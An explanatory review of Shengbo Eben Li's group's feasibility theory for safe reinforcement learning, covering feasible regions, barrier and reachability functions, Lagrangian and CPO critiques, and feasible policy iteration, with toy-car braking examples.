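# Shengbo Eben Li's theory of feasibility in safe reinforcement learning

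## What feasibility means, and why infeasible states break constrained training

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the controller must respect, such as never touching the car in front. Shengbo Eben Li, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, leads a group that works on the strict version of this problem, in which a single violation at any moment counts as failure. His faculty page, Tsinghua University's *Shengbo Eben LI*, lists autonomous vehicles, reinforcement learning and optimal control among his interests. His students, above all Yujie Yang, led most of the papers behind the feasibility theory.

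The theory starts from the fact that a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. A car moving fast enough a few metres from a wall will hit it whatever the driver does, so a requirement to stay safe from that state cannot be met. Li's group argues that imposing the requirement there also does harm in states where safety was possible.

### Feasible states and feasible regions

The definitions below follow Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step the system is in some state x, which for a car might be its distance to an obstacle and its speed. A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action. The action earns a reward and moves the system to a next state, with no element of chance in this setting. The value of a policy from a given starting state is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

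V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Safety comes in through a state constraint, an inequality h(x) ≤ 0 that must hold at every time step, without end. If x includes the distance to an obstacle, h can simply be minus that distance.

A state is feasible if at least one policy, starting there, satisfies the state constraint forever. The feasible region of a policy is the set of states from which that policy satisfies the constraint forever, and the maximum feasible region is the set of all feasible states. Every policy's feasible region therefore lies inside the maximum one, and a poor policy's region may be far smaller or even empty. Nobody can check the definition directly because it involves infinitely many time steps. The group therefore represents a region by a feasibility function, which is zero or negative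 inside the region and positive outside it.

The group wants a policy whose feasible region equals the maximum feasible region and which has the highest value among all such policies. Yang and colleagues want the region to be large because it is the area in which one can safely switch on the controller, and because a larger region leaves more room for high-reward trajectories.

For example, a toy car is at distance d from an obstacle and has speed v, both whole numbers. At each step, d falls by v, and the car either brakes, which lowers v by 1 to a minimum of 0, or coasts, which leaves v unchanged. The car crashes if d falls below 0. From (d=3, v=2), braking leads to (1, 1) and then to (0, 0), where the car has stopped without crashing. From (1, 2), the next distance is −1 whatever the car does. So (1, 2) is infeasible even though it currently satisfies the constraint d ≥ 0.

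The crash can also come more than one step later. From (2, 2), braking gives (0, 1), which is still legal, but the car crosses the line on the next step. A car that brakes at every step covers v + (v−1) + … + 1 = v(v+1)/2 before it stops, so the maximum feasible region consists of the states with d ≥ v(v+1)/2. The car needs at least one unit of distance at speed 1, three at speed 2, and six at speed 3. The feasible region of the policy "always brake" is this whole set. The policy "always coast" is safe only from a standstill. From (3, 2), coasting leads to (1, 2), where it is too late to brake. Braking at (3, 2) would have stopped the car in time, so that state is feasible even though it is outside the coasting policy's feasible region.

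Real cars have a boundary of the same shape. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from Li's group, calculates it for emergency braking with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v is v²/10, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop.

### A budget for average cost

The standard framework for constraints in reinforcement learning draws no such boundary. It is the constrained Markov decision process, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with added cost functions and a limit on each. With a single cost, the task is to

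maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b,

where J(π) is the expected discounted reward, J_C(π) the expected discounted cost and b the budget. Both expectations run over the random choice of starting state. To express a state constraint in this form, one charges a cost of 1 whenever h(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise.

Li's group objects to both kinds of averaging in J_C. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) point out that a sum over time spreads the danger of one moment across a whole trajectory, although a collision can happen in a single time step. Ma and colleagues object more strongly to the average over starting states. Even when that average stays within the budget, any particular state may be unsafe, and there is no way to tell from the trained policy which ones are.

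A single infeasible starting state can leave a constrained problem with no solution. Suppose half of all episodes start at (3, 2) and half at (1, 2), and a crash ends the episode with an undiscounted cost of 1. Every episode from (1, 2) crashes, so J_C(π) is at least 0.5 for every policy. With a budget of zero, every policy therefore violates the constraint, even one that brakes perfectly from (3, 2).

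Raising the budget only partly helps. The problem is unsolvable with any budget below 0.5. A budget of 0.6 makes it solvable but also allows a randomised policy that crashes in a fifth of the episodes from (3, 2), since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Only a budget of exactly 0.5 forces the policy to be safe wherever it can be, and the designer can't pick that number without already knowing what share of the starting states is infeasible, which is a good part of the answer. Yu and colleagues call choosing the threshold tricky.

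Keeping infeasible states out of the training set is also hard, because it requires knowing which states are infeasible. Yu and colleagues note that a common choice is to draw starting states uniformly from all those that satisfy the constraint at the first moment, and some of these will inevitably be infeasible. For the toy car, with distances from 0 to 9 and speeds from 0 to 4, all 50 states satisfy the constraint, but 20 of them are infeasible.

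What happens when an algorithm trains on such a problem anyway? Many methods use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works as a price on cost. The policy maximises

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b),

and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − b)).

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit b and falls when the cost is below it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same scheme, except that the signs here are reversed because the constraint is on costs. In the braking example with b = 0 and η = 0.1, the violation never drops below 0.5, so λ gains at least 0.05 per update and never falls. Starting from zero, it reaches at least 50 after 1,000 updates.

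The damage shows at (3, 2). Although a perfectly safe policy would incur no penalty there, learning relies on estimated costs, and λ multiplies the errors in those estimates. If two safe actions differ by 1 in reward, an error of 0.02 in the estimated probability of a crash is enough, at λ = 50, to cancel the difference. After another thousand updates, λ has grown enough that an error of 0.01 will do it. Noise in the cost estimates then hides differences in reward in precisely the states where there was something to optimise. Ma and colleagues warn that continued optimisation of infeasible starting states "will damage the performance", and they prove, for a variant with one multiplier per state, that the multiplier of an infeasible state goes to infinity.

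Achiam and colleagues offer some evidence of how sensitive training is to this penalty coefficient, from tasks they did not design around infeasible starts. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a fixed coefficient of 1, the robot accumulated massive safety violations. With a coefficient of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to collect any reward. These values do not carry over to the toy car, whose rewards have a different scale, but the results suggest that a coefficient that climbs without limit is a serious problem.

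### The charges against Lagrangian methods and CPO

Yang and colleagues sort existing methods into two families and find fault with both. Their criticism covers infeasible starts, but also cases where a safe policy exists.

Lagrangian methods, they argue, are slow because each multiplier update requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. The methods also oscillate. The multiplier overshoots and the policy becomes overly conservative, then the multiplier falls and constraint violations return. Any theoretical guarantees about the end of training don't extend to the policies produced along the way.

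The criticism that Lagrangian methods are slow applies more to the textbook version than to the practical one. Paternain and colleagues observe that implementations commonly update the policy and multiplier in parallel, with the policy on the faster schedule, which removes the inner loop. Researchers outside the group have found support for the other criticisms. Achiam and colleagues ran a Lagrangian baseline and found that it usually ended with a policy that met the constraint but did not meet it consistently during training. In the circle task, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its constraint violations then spiked faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward. Other researchers have since damped the oscillations by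 adjusting the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard feedback method from control engineering. Yang and colleagues accept that this helps in practice but reply that it still guarantees nothing about intermediate policies.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), proposed by Achiam and colleagues, is the main example of the other family. At each update, it considers policies that are close to the current one and whose cost, by a linear approximation, stays within the limit, and it picks the one with the greatest expected gain in reward. It does this without a penalty weight that changes slowly across updates. If no nearby policy qualifies, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost without regard to reward.

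Yang and colleagues object that this fallback is likely to dominate early training. A newly initialised policy acts more or less at random and may need many updates to satisfy the constraint, yet CPO applies the full constraint from the first update. The algorithm makes no progress on reward until the policy satisfies the constraint, and they blame this for overly cautious behaviour and inefficient training. They instead propose an update that increases reward inside the policy's current feasible region and improves safety outside it.

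Achiam and colleagues have a fair answer to part of this objection. They prove that the idealised form of their update always has a solution if the initial policy satisfies the constraint, and they attribute later failures to approximation error. In their experiments, CPO brought the cost close to its limit in every environment without giving up reward. Whether the group's objection applies therefore depends on where training begins. A robot that cannot yet run hardly ever leaves its safe zone, so CPO starts with the constraint satisfied. If a car begins at speed and brakes at random, CPO starts with the constraint violated. With half the episodes starting at (1, 2) and a budget of zero, no policy ever satisfies the constraint, so CPO would only reduce cost, apart from errors in the linear approximation.

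CPO's guarantee during training is also limited. Each update can exceed the cost budget, and Achiam and colleagues' bound on the excess contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The bound applies to expected cost, so even a tight version would not rule out a crash from a particular state.

### What the duality theorem covers

A cost budget is still reasonable for the many limits that only need to hold on average, such as limits on energy use, wear, or occasional detours into undesirable areas. Paternain and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a river by one of two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The designer can express this requirement exactly with a small positive budget, and in their simulation the agent learned to take the safe bridge.

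Paternain and colleagues also supply the best theoretical defence of Lagrangian methods. For any fixed λ, the maximum of the combined objective is an upper bound on the reward that any policy can earn within the constraint. The lowest of these bounds is the dual value, and its distance from the true optimum is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, minimising over λ gives the true optimal value. They prove that constrained reinforcement learning has zero gap, even though it is non-convex in the policy and non-convex problems often have a gap. Their proof describes each policy by the discounted frequency with which it visits every pair of state and action. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any mixture of two policies' frequencies belongs to some third policy, so the problem becomes a linear program. Neural networks can only approximate an arbitrary policy, which introduces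 a loss proportional to the approximation error.

Besides bounded rewards, the theorem requires Slater's condition, or strict feasibility, which means that some policy must satisfy the constraint with a margin, here J_C(π) < b. If b is zero, no policy can meet this condition, because costs are never negative and so J_C(π) is never below zero. This holds even if every starting state is feasible and a perfectly safe policy exists. Strict safety requires a budget of zero. The group's tutorial, *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), notes that a zero limit on cumulative cost is equivalent to a zero cost at every step. The bridge problem satisfies Slater's condition, because a policy can avoid the unsafe bridge more than 99% of the time, but the problem that Li's group studies does not. In the 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues cite the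 theorem as the theoretical basis of Lagrangian methods but leave out the condition, although it would have supported their argument.

Duality can hold even when the budget is zero, because Slater's condition is sufficient for a zero gap but not necessary. The toy car problem, with its cap on distance and speed, is a finite linear program, so duality holds as long as some policy satisfies the constraint. If every episode began at (3, 2), a Lagrangian method would have a valid target even at b = 0. When half of them begin at (1, 2), no policy satisfies the constraint, so there is no optimum for the dual to match. Paternain and colleagues note that an infeasible problem yields an infinite multiplier. Their bound on the number of updates grows with the squared distance between the initial and optimal multipliers, so in that case the bound is infinite.

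## Choosing a feasibility function: barrier, reachability and cost functions

A constraint that applies to each state separately avoids the averaging, but it must hold at infinitely many steps, so designers replace it with a condition that covers only a few steps. In a tutorial from April 2024, revised in January 2026, Yang and colleagues examine how this replacement affects safety and how to choose a good condition.

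### Why the theory of predictive control was not enough

Control engineers met this problem earlier, in model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and plans again from the resulting state. An acceptable plan can lead to a state from which no acceptable plan exists. MPC theory calls a problem persistently feasible if optimal plans never lead to such a state, and strongly feasible if no acceptable plan does, optimal or not.

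Both notions assume that every action comes from a plan that satisfies the constraint. A half-trained policy may not meet this assumption, because it may well violate the constraint in its own training problem. It is still useful to know from which states the policy is safe, since further training has to improve on that. Yang and colleagues argue that MPC theory can't identify these states, because its notions of feasibility apply to the optimisation problem rather than the policy.

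They therefore treat the state, the constraint and the policy as three separate things, and they split the constraint in two. The real-time constraint is the state constraint itself, which the task sets and the designer cannot change. The virtual-time constraint is what the designer writes into the optimisation problem in its place:

g(xᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, 1, …, n,

where x₀ is the current state and xᵢ the predicted state i steps later. The designer may choose g and n freely, except that g(x₀) ≤ 0 must imply h(x₀) ≤ 0.

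### Initial and endless feasibility

A state is initially feasible if some policy can satisfy the virtual-time constraint from that state at the current step, but the constraint may become unsatisfiable at the next step. A state is endlessly feasible if the constraint stays satisfiable at every later step, whichever initially feasible policy the controller follows. The definition covers every such policy because the constraint only determines which policies are acceptable, and the controller then chooses among them by reward.

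Suppose the designer of the toy car checks only that the distance is non-negative now and at the next step. At (3, 2) both actions pass, since the next distance is 1 either way, so the state is initially feasible. But a reward for speed would favour coasting, which leads to (1, 2), where neither action passes, so (3, 2) is not endlessly feasible. If the designer checks two steps ahead, coasting at (3, 2) fails because the second distance would be −1, so the car has to brake, and it stops in time.

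Checking two steps ahead is not enough for every state. At (4, 2), the check still lets the car coast to the infeasible state (2, 2), because the distance after two steps is exactly 0. Checking three steps ahead is enough for all speeds up to 2. In general, the number of steps checked has to be at least one more than the car's top speed.

The same two definitions apply to a single policy, which makes the theory usable during training. A policy is initially feasible in a state if it satisfies the virtual-time constraint from that state, and endlessly feasible if it continues to satisfy the constraint from every state it reaches. "Always brake" is endlessly feasible at (3, 2) even under the one-step check, although the state itself is not endlessly feasible under that check.

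Yang and colleagues prove that the largest endlessly feasible region any virtual-time constraint can produce is the maximum feasible region. They also prove that if a constraint is weaker than the real one, meaning that every policy satisfying the real constraint also satisfies it, then weakening it further can only shrink the endlessly feasible region and enlarge the initially feasible one. The maximum feasible region contains the endlessly feasible region and lies within the initially feasible one.

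The one-step check is an extreme case. Its initially feasible region contains every state with d ≥ v, including (2, 2), from which the car cannot avoid a violation. Its endlessly feasible region contains only states where the car is stationary, because a moving car may always coast until it can no longer stop in time. The ordering does not carry over to constraints stricter than the real one. Tightening such a constraint can shrink or enlarge the endlessly feasible region, since it removes states but also removes policies that might have led to a violation.

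The tutorial's design rule is therefore that the initially feasible, endlessly feasible and maximum regions should coincide. An optimal policy is then safe from every state where safety is possible, and the designer only has to check whether the constraint can be satisfied now. The infinite constraint achieves this, but it is the source of the original difficulty. Requiring the next state to lie in the maximum feasible region also achieves it, but the designer would have to know that region already. A feasibility function makes it possible to use a condition on only one or two steps instead.

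### Functions that mark an invariant set

A set of states is control invariant if, from each state in it, some action keeps the system in the set. If every state in the set also satisfies h(x) ≤ 0, a controller can stay safe forever by never leaving the set. The first family of feasibility functions identifies such sets.

Its best-known member is the control barrier function. In the tutorial's definition, B must be positive wherever h is positive, and from every state some action must achieve

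B(x′) − B(x) ≤ −α(B(x)),

where x′ is the next state and α a strictly increasing function with |α(z)| ≤ |z|. With the common choice α(z) = ρz, this becomes B(x′) ≤ (1 − ρ)B(x). Inside the region B is negative, so −B is a safety margin, and a decay rate ρ of 0.1 means that one step may use up at most a tenth of it.

The constraint function itself is no use as a barrier for the toy car. The next distance is d − v whether the car brakes or coasts, so a condition on distance alone has no hold on the action. A barrier that includes the speed works:

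B = −d + v(v+1)/2.

B is zero or negative exactly on the maximum feasible region. Braking leaves B unchanged, because the distance lost equals the reduction in stopping distance, so braking always satisfies the rule inside the region. Outside the region, no action satisfies it. At (5, 3), for example, B is 1, and no action lowers it to 0.9. B therefore does not strictly meet the tutorial's definition, which requires the inequality to hold at every state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) requires it only inside the safe set, so B qualifies under that definition. This weaker condition is enough to keep a car in the region once it is there.

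The safety index, which Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka (both also authors of the tutorial) proposed in 2014, comes with more of a recipe. It adds time derivatives to the constraint function,

φ = h + k₁ḣ + … + kₙh⁽ⁿ⁾,

going far enough that the action directly affects how φ changes. The coefficients must give 1 + k₁s + … + kₙsⁿ only negative real roots. When the actions have limits, as brakes do, the designer must also choose the coefficients so that some available action keeps φ from rising at the boundary. The feasibility function is max{φ, h}, and the rule for each step is

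φ(x′) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

Inside the region φ must not become positive, and outside it must fall by at least η per step.

For the toy car, the recipe gives φ = −d + kv, whose boundary is a straight line. If the top speed is 4, the smallest whole number k that makes the region invariant is 4. The car then needs a distance of 8 at speed 2, although 3 would be enough. The designer can recover much of the lost region by replacing h with a nonlinear function that has the same sign, which bends the boundary. Overly conservative regions like this one are typical of the family. Neither the barrier nor the index provides a general method for finding the maximum region, and both usually require a known model of the system.

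### Functions that sum up a whole trajectory

The second family compresses the infinite list of constraints into one number, F(x). For a policy π, F(x) ≤ 0 exactly when the trajectory from x under π never violates the constraint. Yang and colleagues call this constraint aggregation and describe three versions. Below, c(x) is 1 if h(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of steps until the first violation. The last two columns give the values for the toy car under full braking, with γ = 0.9.

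| Function | Definition | Recursive equation | (5, 3) | (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost value function | F(x) = Σ γᵗc(xₜ) | F(x) = c(x) + γF(x′) | 7.29 | 0 |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability function | F(x) = maxₜ h(xₜ) | F(x) = max{h(x), F(x′)} | 1 | 0 |
| Constraint decay function | F(x) = γᴺ | F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γF(x′) | 0.729 | 0 |

From (5, 3), braking leads to (2, 2), (0, 1) and then (−1, 0), where the car stops one unit past the line. The reachability value is the worst violation, which is 1. The first violation comes after three steps, so the decay value is 0.9³ = 0.729. The cost value is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29, because the car stays past the line forever. From (3, 2), the car stops exactly at the line, and all three functions are 0.

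From (4, 2), which is inside the region, braking stops the car with one unit to spare. The reachability value is −1, which gives this margin, while the other two values are again 0. Yang and colleagues prefer the reachability function when the constraint is a continuous quantity such as distance, because the cost function typically records only whether a violation occurred.

Because these functions satisfy recursive equations, an algorithm can fit them to sampled transitions without a model of the system, much as it fits an ordinary value function. To find the maximum feasible region, one replaces F(x′) on the right with its minimum over actions. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) points out that a large enough constant also solves the reachability equation, so practical versions add a discount factor. In theory this family of functions can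 recover the maximum feasible region in any system, although a network that approximates F will make errors.

There are two ways to turn F into a virtual-time constraint. The first is to require F(x₀) ≤ 0 for the policy that the algorithm is optimising, in which case the initially and endlessly feasible regions both equal the maximum feasible region. The second is to take F from a fixed policy and require F ≤ 0 at the current and next states, which is easier to compute but limits the controller to that policy's feasible region. For example, the toy car keeps the whole maximum region if the fixed policy is "always brake", but may not move at all if it is "always coast".

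### One region, two behaviours

Yang and colleagues conclude that most existing safety constraints are feasibility functions applied in different forms. This works well as a statement about regions. The toy barrier B is also the reachability function of "always brake", with value 1 at (5, 3) and 0 at (3, 2).

However, the two methods apply different rules to that one function. At (5, 2), B is −2. Coasting leads to (3, 2), where B is 0. The reachability rule only requires the next value to be at most 0, so it allows coasting. The barrier rule with a decay rate ρ of 0.1 requires −1.8 or less, so the car must brake. On a long enough road, a car at speed 2 may coast under the reachability rule as long as d is at least 5. Under the barrier rule, d must be at least 23. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent functions do not give equivalent constraints. The decay rate in effect sets how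 cautious the barrier rule is. At ρ = 1 the rule becomes the reachability rule, and as ρ approaches 0 it forbids any loss of margin.

*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021), an earlier attempt at unification, calls reachability the conservative method because it considers a controller that always follows the optimal safety policy and never lets the safety margin shrink. The tutorial's rule intervenes only at the edge of the region. Choi and colleagues noted that this second kind of control is permissive but tends to be jerky, and they looked for something in between. Their function weights the safety margin at each future moment by a growing exponential before taking the worst case. Because the weight is positive, it cannot change the margin's sign, so the region stays the maximum one for the chosen time horizon. The exponent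 sets how fast the controller may approach the boundary. In their simulation of a simple accelerating vehicle, a larger exponent let the vehicle reach a target that the unweighted version kept it from reaching. Their method goes further than the tutorial in how the controller behaves, since the tutorial classifies the two rules but does not merge them.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) unifies the methods differently. It describes every safety filter as a fallback policy, a monitor that checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after a proposed action, and a scheme for overriding actions that fail the check. If the starting state passes the check, the filtered system stays safe whatever the task policy proposes. Reachability filters, barrier filters and filters that simulate the fallback forward are all special cases.

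The tutorial's claimed contribution is that a feasibility function can represent the region of any policy, optimal or not, and need not take the maximum-over-time form. The first part of this claim is not entirely new. The fallback policy of Hsu and colleagues can be arbitrary, and So and colleagues proved, six months before the tutorial appeared, that the maximum-over-time function of any policy is a valid barrier function. The barrier condition holds because the worst future violation can't increase as one follows the policy. There is also a precedent for using other functional forms. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) derives barrier functions from the ordinary discounted value function of a task that gives a reward of 1 for every safe step.

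The tutorial's more distinctive contribution is to separate policy from constraint. A filter theory starts from the fallback's safe set, while the tutorial's theory can also describe a policy that violates its own training constraint in some states and predict how changing the constraint will affect the region. Full unification is still some way off. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues still described the gap between flexible but conservative barriers and the unique maximum set from reachability as an active area of research.

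### The tutorial's experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on emergency braking. Their simulated car updates every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 10 m/s². Its reward is minus the squared deceleration, so it does best by braking as little as possible. They mapped the regions by running MPC under different constraints, starting an episode from every state on a grid.

With the plain distance constraint over a short horizon, the MPC controller crashed from states where it could have stopped. As the horizon grew, its endlessly feasible region expanded and the initially feasible region shrank, consistent with the theorem on weaker constraints. At ten steps, both nearly matched the maximum region. Ten steps last one second, the time this car takes to stop from 10 m/s.

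For the barrier B = −d + kv², the two regions coincided at every k tested, but their size varied greatly with k. At 10 m/s, k = 0.5 requires a distance of 50 metres, while k = 0.05 requires only 5. The controller with k = 0.5 braked immediately, while the one with k = 0.05 held its speed for a while first. With k = 0.05, the barrier equals the reachability function used in the experiment, but the reachability controller was still less cautious than the barrier controller, as in the toy example.

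The value k = 0.05 comes from the continuous-time stopping distance. It is slightly too low for the simulated car, which travels for 0.1 seconds at its old speed before braking takes effect. From 10 m/s the car needs 5.5 metres to stop rather than 5, a small error next to the 45-metre difference between the distances given by the two values of k. The delay also means that full braking raises B by 0.05 per step, so with Yang and colleagues' decay rate of 0.1, no action satisfies the barrier rule within half a metre of the boundary. They say that they set the rate empirically without verifying the condition.

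How well the safety index worked depended on its parameters. With φ = 0.12 − dⁿ + kv, setting n = 0.5 and k = 0.23 gave a feasible region that matched the maximum. Setting n = 2 and k = 5 violates a published design rule for cars with limited brakes, and the endlessly feasible region was smaller than the initially feasible one. A rough calculation for a car moving at 10 m/s shows why. The index puts the boundary at about 7.1 metres, and staying inside it would require a deceleration of about 28 m/s², nearly three times the car's maximum.

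The experiment also tracked policies during training with the group's feasible policy iteration. Under the ten-step distance constraint, the policy had a small feasible region after 10 iterations and crashed when it started at high speeds. After 10,000 iterations, its region was close to that of MPC. Early policies under the safety index and reachability constraints had initially feasible regions much larger than their endlessly feasible ones, because these constraints only require the next state to stay inside the set each function defines. Under the barrier constraint, the two regions nearly coincided throughout training. The system had only two state variables and a known maximum feasible region. The reachability function came from a formula for full braking, so the experiment did not test whether an algorithm could find the maximum region by itself.

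A second task, in which a unicycle has to pass a circular obstacle, did use a learned reachability function. The function's region was significantly larger than those of the hand-designed barriers and close to that of a long-horizon distance constraint. The barriers' regions were smaller partly because their formula starts from a distance of 0.7 metres, while the task requires only 0.5. Some trajectories that started outside the barrier's region still avoided the obstacle.

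## Training a policy separately inside and outside its feasible region

Once a feasibility function identifies the region where a policy is safe, training can treat states inside and outside that region differently. Li's group first achieved part of this effect with Lagrange multipliers and later built it into the update rule.

### One multiplier for each state

With a single multiplier, crashes from a hopeless state like (1, 2) raise the penalty at (3, 2) too. In 2021 Ma and colleagues gave every state its own multiplier. Their algorithm, feasible actor-critic, trains the policy to maximise

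E[V(x) − λ(x)(C(x) − b)],

where the average E runs over starting states, C(x) is the expected discounted cost from x, and b is the limit on that cost. A neural network supplies λ(x), because a continuous system has too many states for a table.

Each update changes λ(x) in proportion to C(x) − b, so the multiplier of an infeasible state grows without bound, while that of a feasible state stops growing once the policy meets the limit. The trained multiplier can therefore indicate feasibility. A value of zero means the state is well inside the feasible region, a finite positive value means it is on the boundary, and an infinite value means it is infeasible. Since a network can't output infinity, Ma and colleagues set a cut-off, estimated by comparing the average sizes of the reward and cost gradients. The cut-off was 2 in their navigation tasks.

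This test is rough because the size of a multiplier also depends on how often training visited the state and how long the policy took to become safe there. A feasible state that was hard to learn can therefore end up above the cut-off. Ma and colleagues illustrate the test with one episode from each of two tasks, which is thin evidence. In one episode, the multiplier was above 2 while moving blocks stood in the robot's way and fell quickly once they had moved on. The paper lists a more accurate reading of the multiplier as future work.

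The evidence on safety is better. The two navigation tasks allowed unsafe actions up to 10% of the time. In 100 test episodes per task, feasible actor-critic exceeded that limit 3 times on one task and 8 times on the other, while CPO and two Lagrangian methods exceeded it between 47 and 77 times. But feasible actor-critic also collected the least reward on both tasks.

Ma and colleagues offer a theorem that the best reward in the statewise problem is at least as high as in the averaged one, but this can hold only when the two are equal. If every starting state is feasible, a policy that meets the limit from each state also meets it on average, as another theorem in the same paper shows. Every policy allowed in the statewise problem is then allowed in the averaged one, so the best reward in the averaged problem is at least as high. The error is in a lemma, where they minimise a jointly convex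 function over one variable and call the result concave in the other, when it is convex.

### The worst violation as the constraint

A year later, Yu and colleagues kept the statewise multiplier but replaced the discounted cost with the reachability function, which is the worst violation along the trajectory. This suits strict safety better because a discounted cost is never negative, so with a limit of zero the multiplier can rise but never fall. The reachability value is negative in states from which the policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, and the multiplier can fall back to zero there.

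Reachability constrained reinforcement learning starts from an ideal problem in which the policy should maximise value subject to F(x) ≤ 0 from feasible starting states, and only minimise F from infeasible ones. But writing down this problem requires knowing the maximum feasible region. The 2024 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* calls this the main challenge of the approach.

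Yu and colleagues get around this by using V(x) − λ(x)F(x) in every state and capping the multiplier at a large value. In an infeasible state, λ rises to the cap, the penalty far outweighs the reward, and the policy minimises the worst violation. For example, at (1, 2) the toy car brakes and overshoots the line by two units instead of continuing. They prove that the solution approaches that of the ideal problem as the cap goes to infinity.

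They also prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, provided that the learning rate is highest for the value estimates, lower for the policy and lowest for the multiplier. On a double integrator, which is a point mass pushed along a line with limited force, the learned region matched the one from a numerical solver. In a harder task, a simulated quadrotor learned to follow a circle without leaving a band of altitudes. A version trained with a barrier function also stayed in the band, but it flew horizontally instead of following the circle.

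Yu and colleagues concede that all this applies only to the policy at the end of training. Their method causes more violations early on because it explores the boundary of the feasible region. Another weakness is that it trains the policy together with its reward and safety values. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which builds on the same feasible set, warns that such joint training can be unstable.

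### Feasible policy iteration, step by step

Feasible policy iteration, which Yang and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in March 2025, drops the multiplier. The current policy's feasible region determines what to optimise in each state. The algorithm can compute this region, so it doesn't need the maximum feasible region in advance. Each iteration has three steps.

1. Policy evaluation computes the value V of the current policy in every state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
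2. Region identification computes the policy's feasibility function F. With the constraint decay function, γᴺ for a first violation after N steps, the algorithm starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the function's recursive equation. Each pass shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ.
3. Region-wise improvement picks a new action in every state. Where F(x) = 0, it maximises r + γV(x′) among the actions whose next state also has F(x′) = 0. Everywhere else it ignores reward and minimises F(x′).

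For example, suppose the toy car receives a reward of −1 for every step on which it brakes, the discount factor is 0.9, and the first policy always coasts. This policy never brakes, so its value is 0 everywhere, but it is safe only when the car is at a standstill.

| | (3, 2) | (3, 1) | (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay function, always coast | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| Value, always coast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
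| Decay function after one update | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value after one update | −1.9 | −1 | −1.9 |
| Value after two updates | −1.9 | −0.81 | −1.71 |

All three states are outside the first policy's feasible region, so the first update is based only on safety. At (5, 2), coasting leads to (3, 2), where F is 0.81, and braking leads to (3, 1), where F is 0.656, so the updated policy brakes. It also brakes in the other two states, and the car now stops in time from all three. But the values fall, from 0 to −1.9 at (5, 2).

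On the second update, the three states are inside the region, so reward now affects the choice of action. At (5, 2), coasting leads to (3, 2), which is now feasible, and is worth 0.9 × (−1.9) = −1.71. Braking is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The car coasts once because discounting reduces the penalty for braking later. At (3, 2), coasting would again have a smaller immediate penalty, but the constraint forbids it because it leads to (1, 2), where F is positive. A third update changes nothing in these states.

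A multiplier would produce the same behaviour more slowly. Suppose (3, 2) had its own multiplier λ, starting at zero and growing by 0.1 times the decay value at each update. Coasting forever incurs a penalty of 0.81λ, while stopping safely gives up 1.9 in reward, so the car would keep coasting until λ passed 2.35, which takes 29 updates. Region-wise improvement takes one update because it does not trade safety off against reward outside the region.

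Yu and colleagues' ideal problem already split the objective by region before 2023. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which also uses separate updates for feasible and infeasible states, traces its split back to them. Feasible policy iteration adds the use of the current policy's region, which gives a guarantee for every policy produced along the way.

### Why the region grows and the value rises

Yang and colleagues prove that the feasible region never shrinks from one iteration to the next. Inside the region, the new action and the old one both lead to a state where F is zero. Outside it, the new action leads to the lowest F available, so it is at least as safe as the old one. Taking one step with the new policy and then following the old policy is therefore at least as safe as following the old policy from the start. Repeating this argument at each later state shows that following the new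 policy throughout is also at least as safe. A state where F was zero therefore keeps F at zero and stays in the region.

By the same argument, value never decreases at states inside the old region. The old action always satisfies the constraint there, because a policy that is safe forever never leaves its own feasible region, so the best permitted action is at least as good as the old one. This guarantee does not hold outside the region, which is why value could drop at (5, 2) on the first update.

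Both quantities also converge geometrically. For safety, the largest gap between the policy's F and the lowest possible value, F*, shrinks to at most γ times its previous size with each iteration. The update picks an action with the lowest F(x′) everywhere, including inside the region, where the minimum is zero. The new F is therefore no higher than the result of one dynamic programming step on the old F, and that step is a contraction with factor γ.

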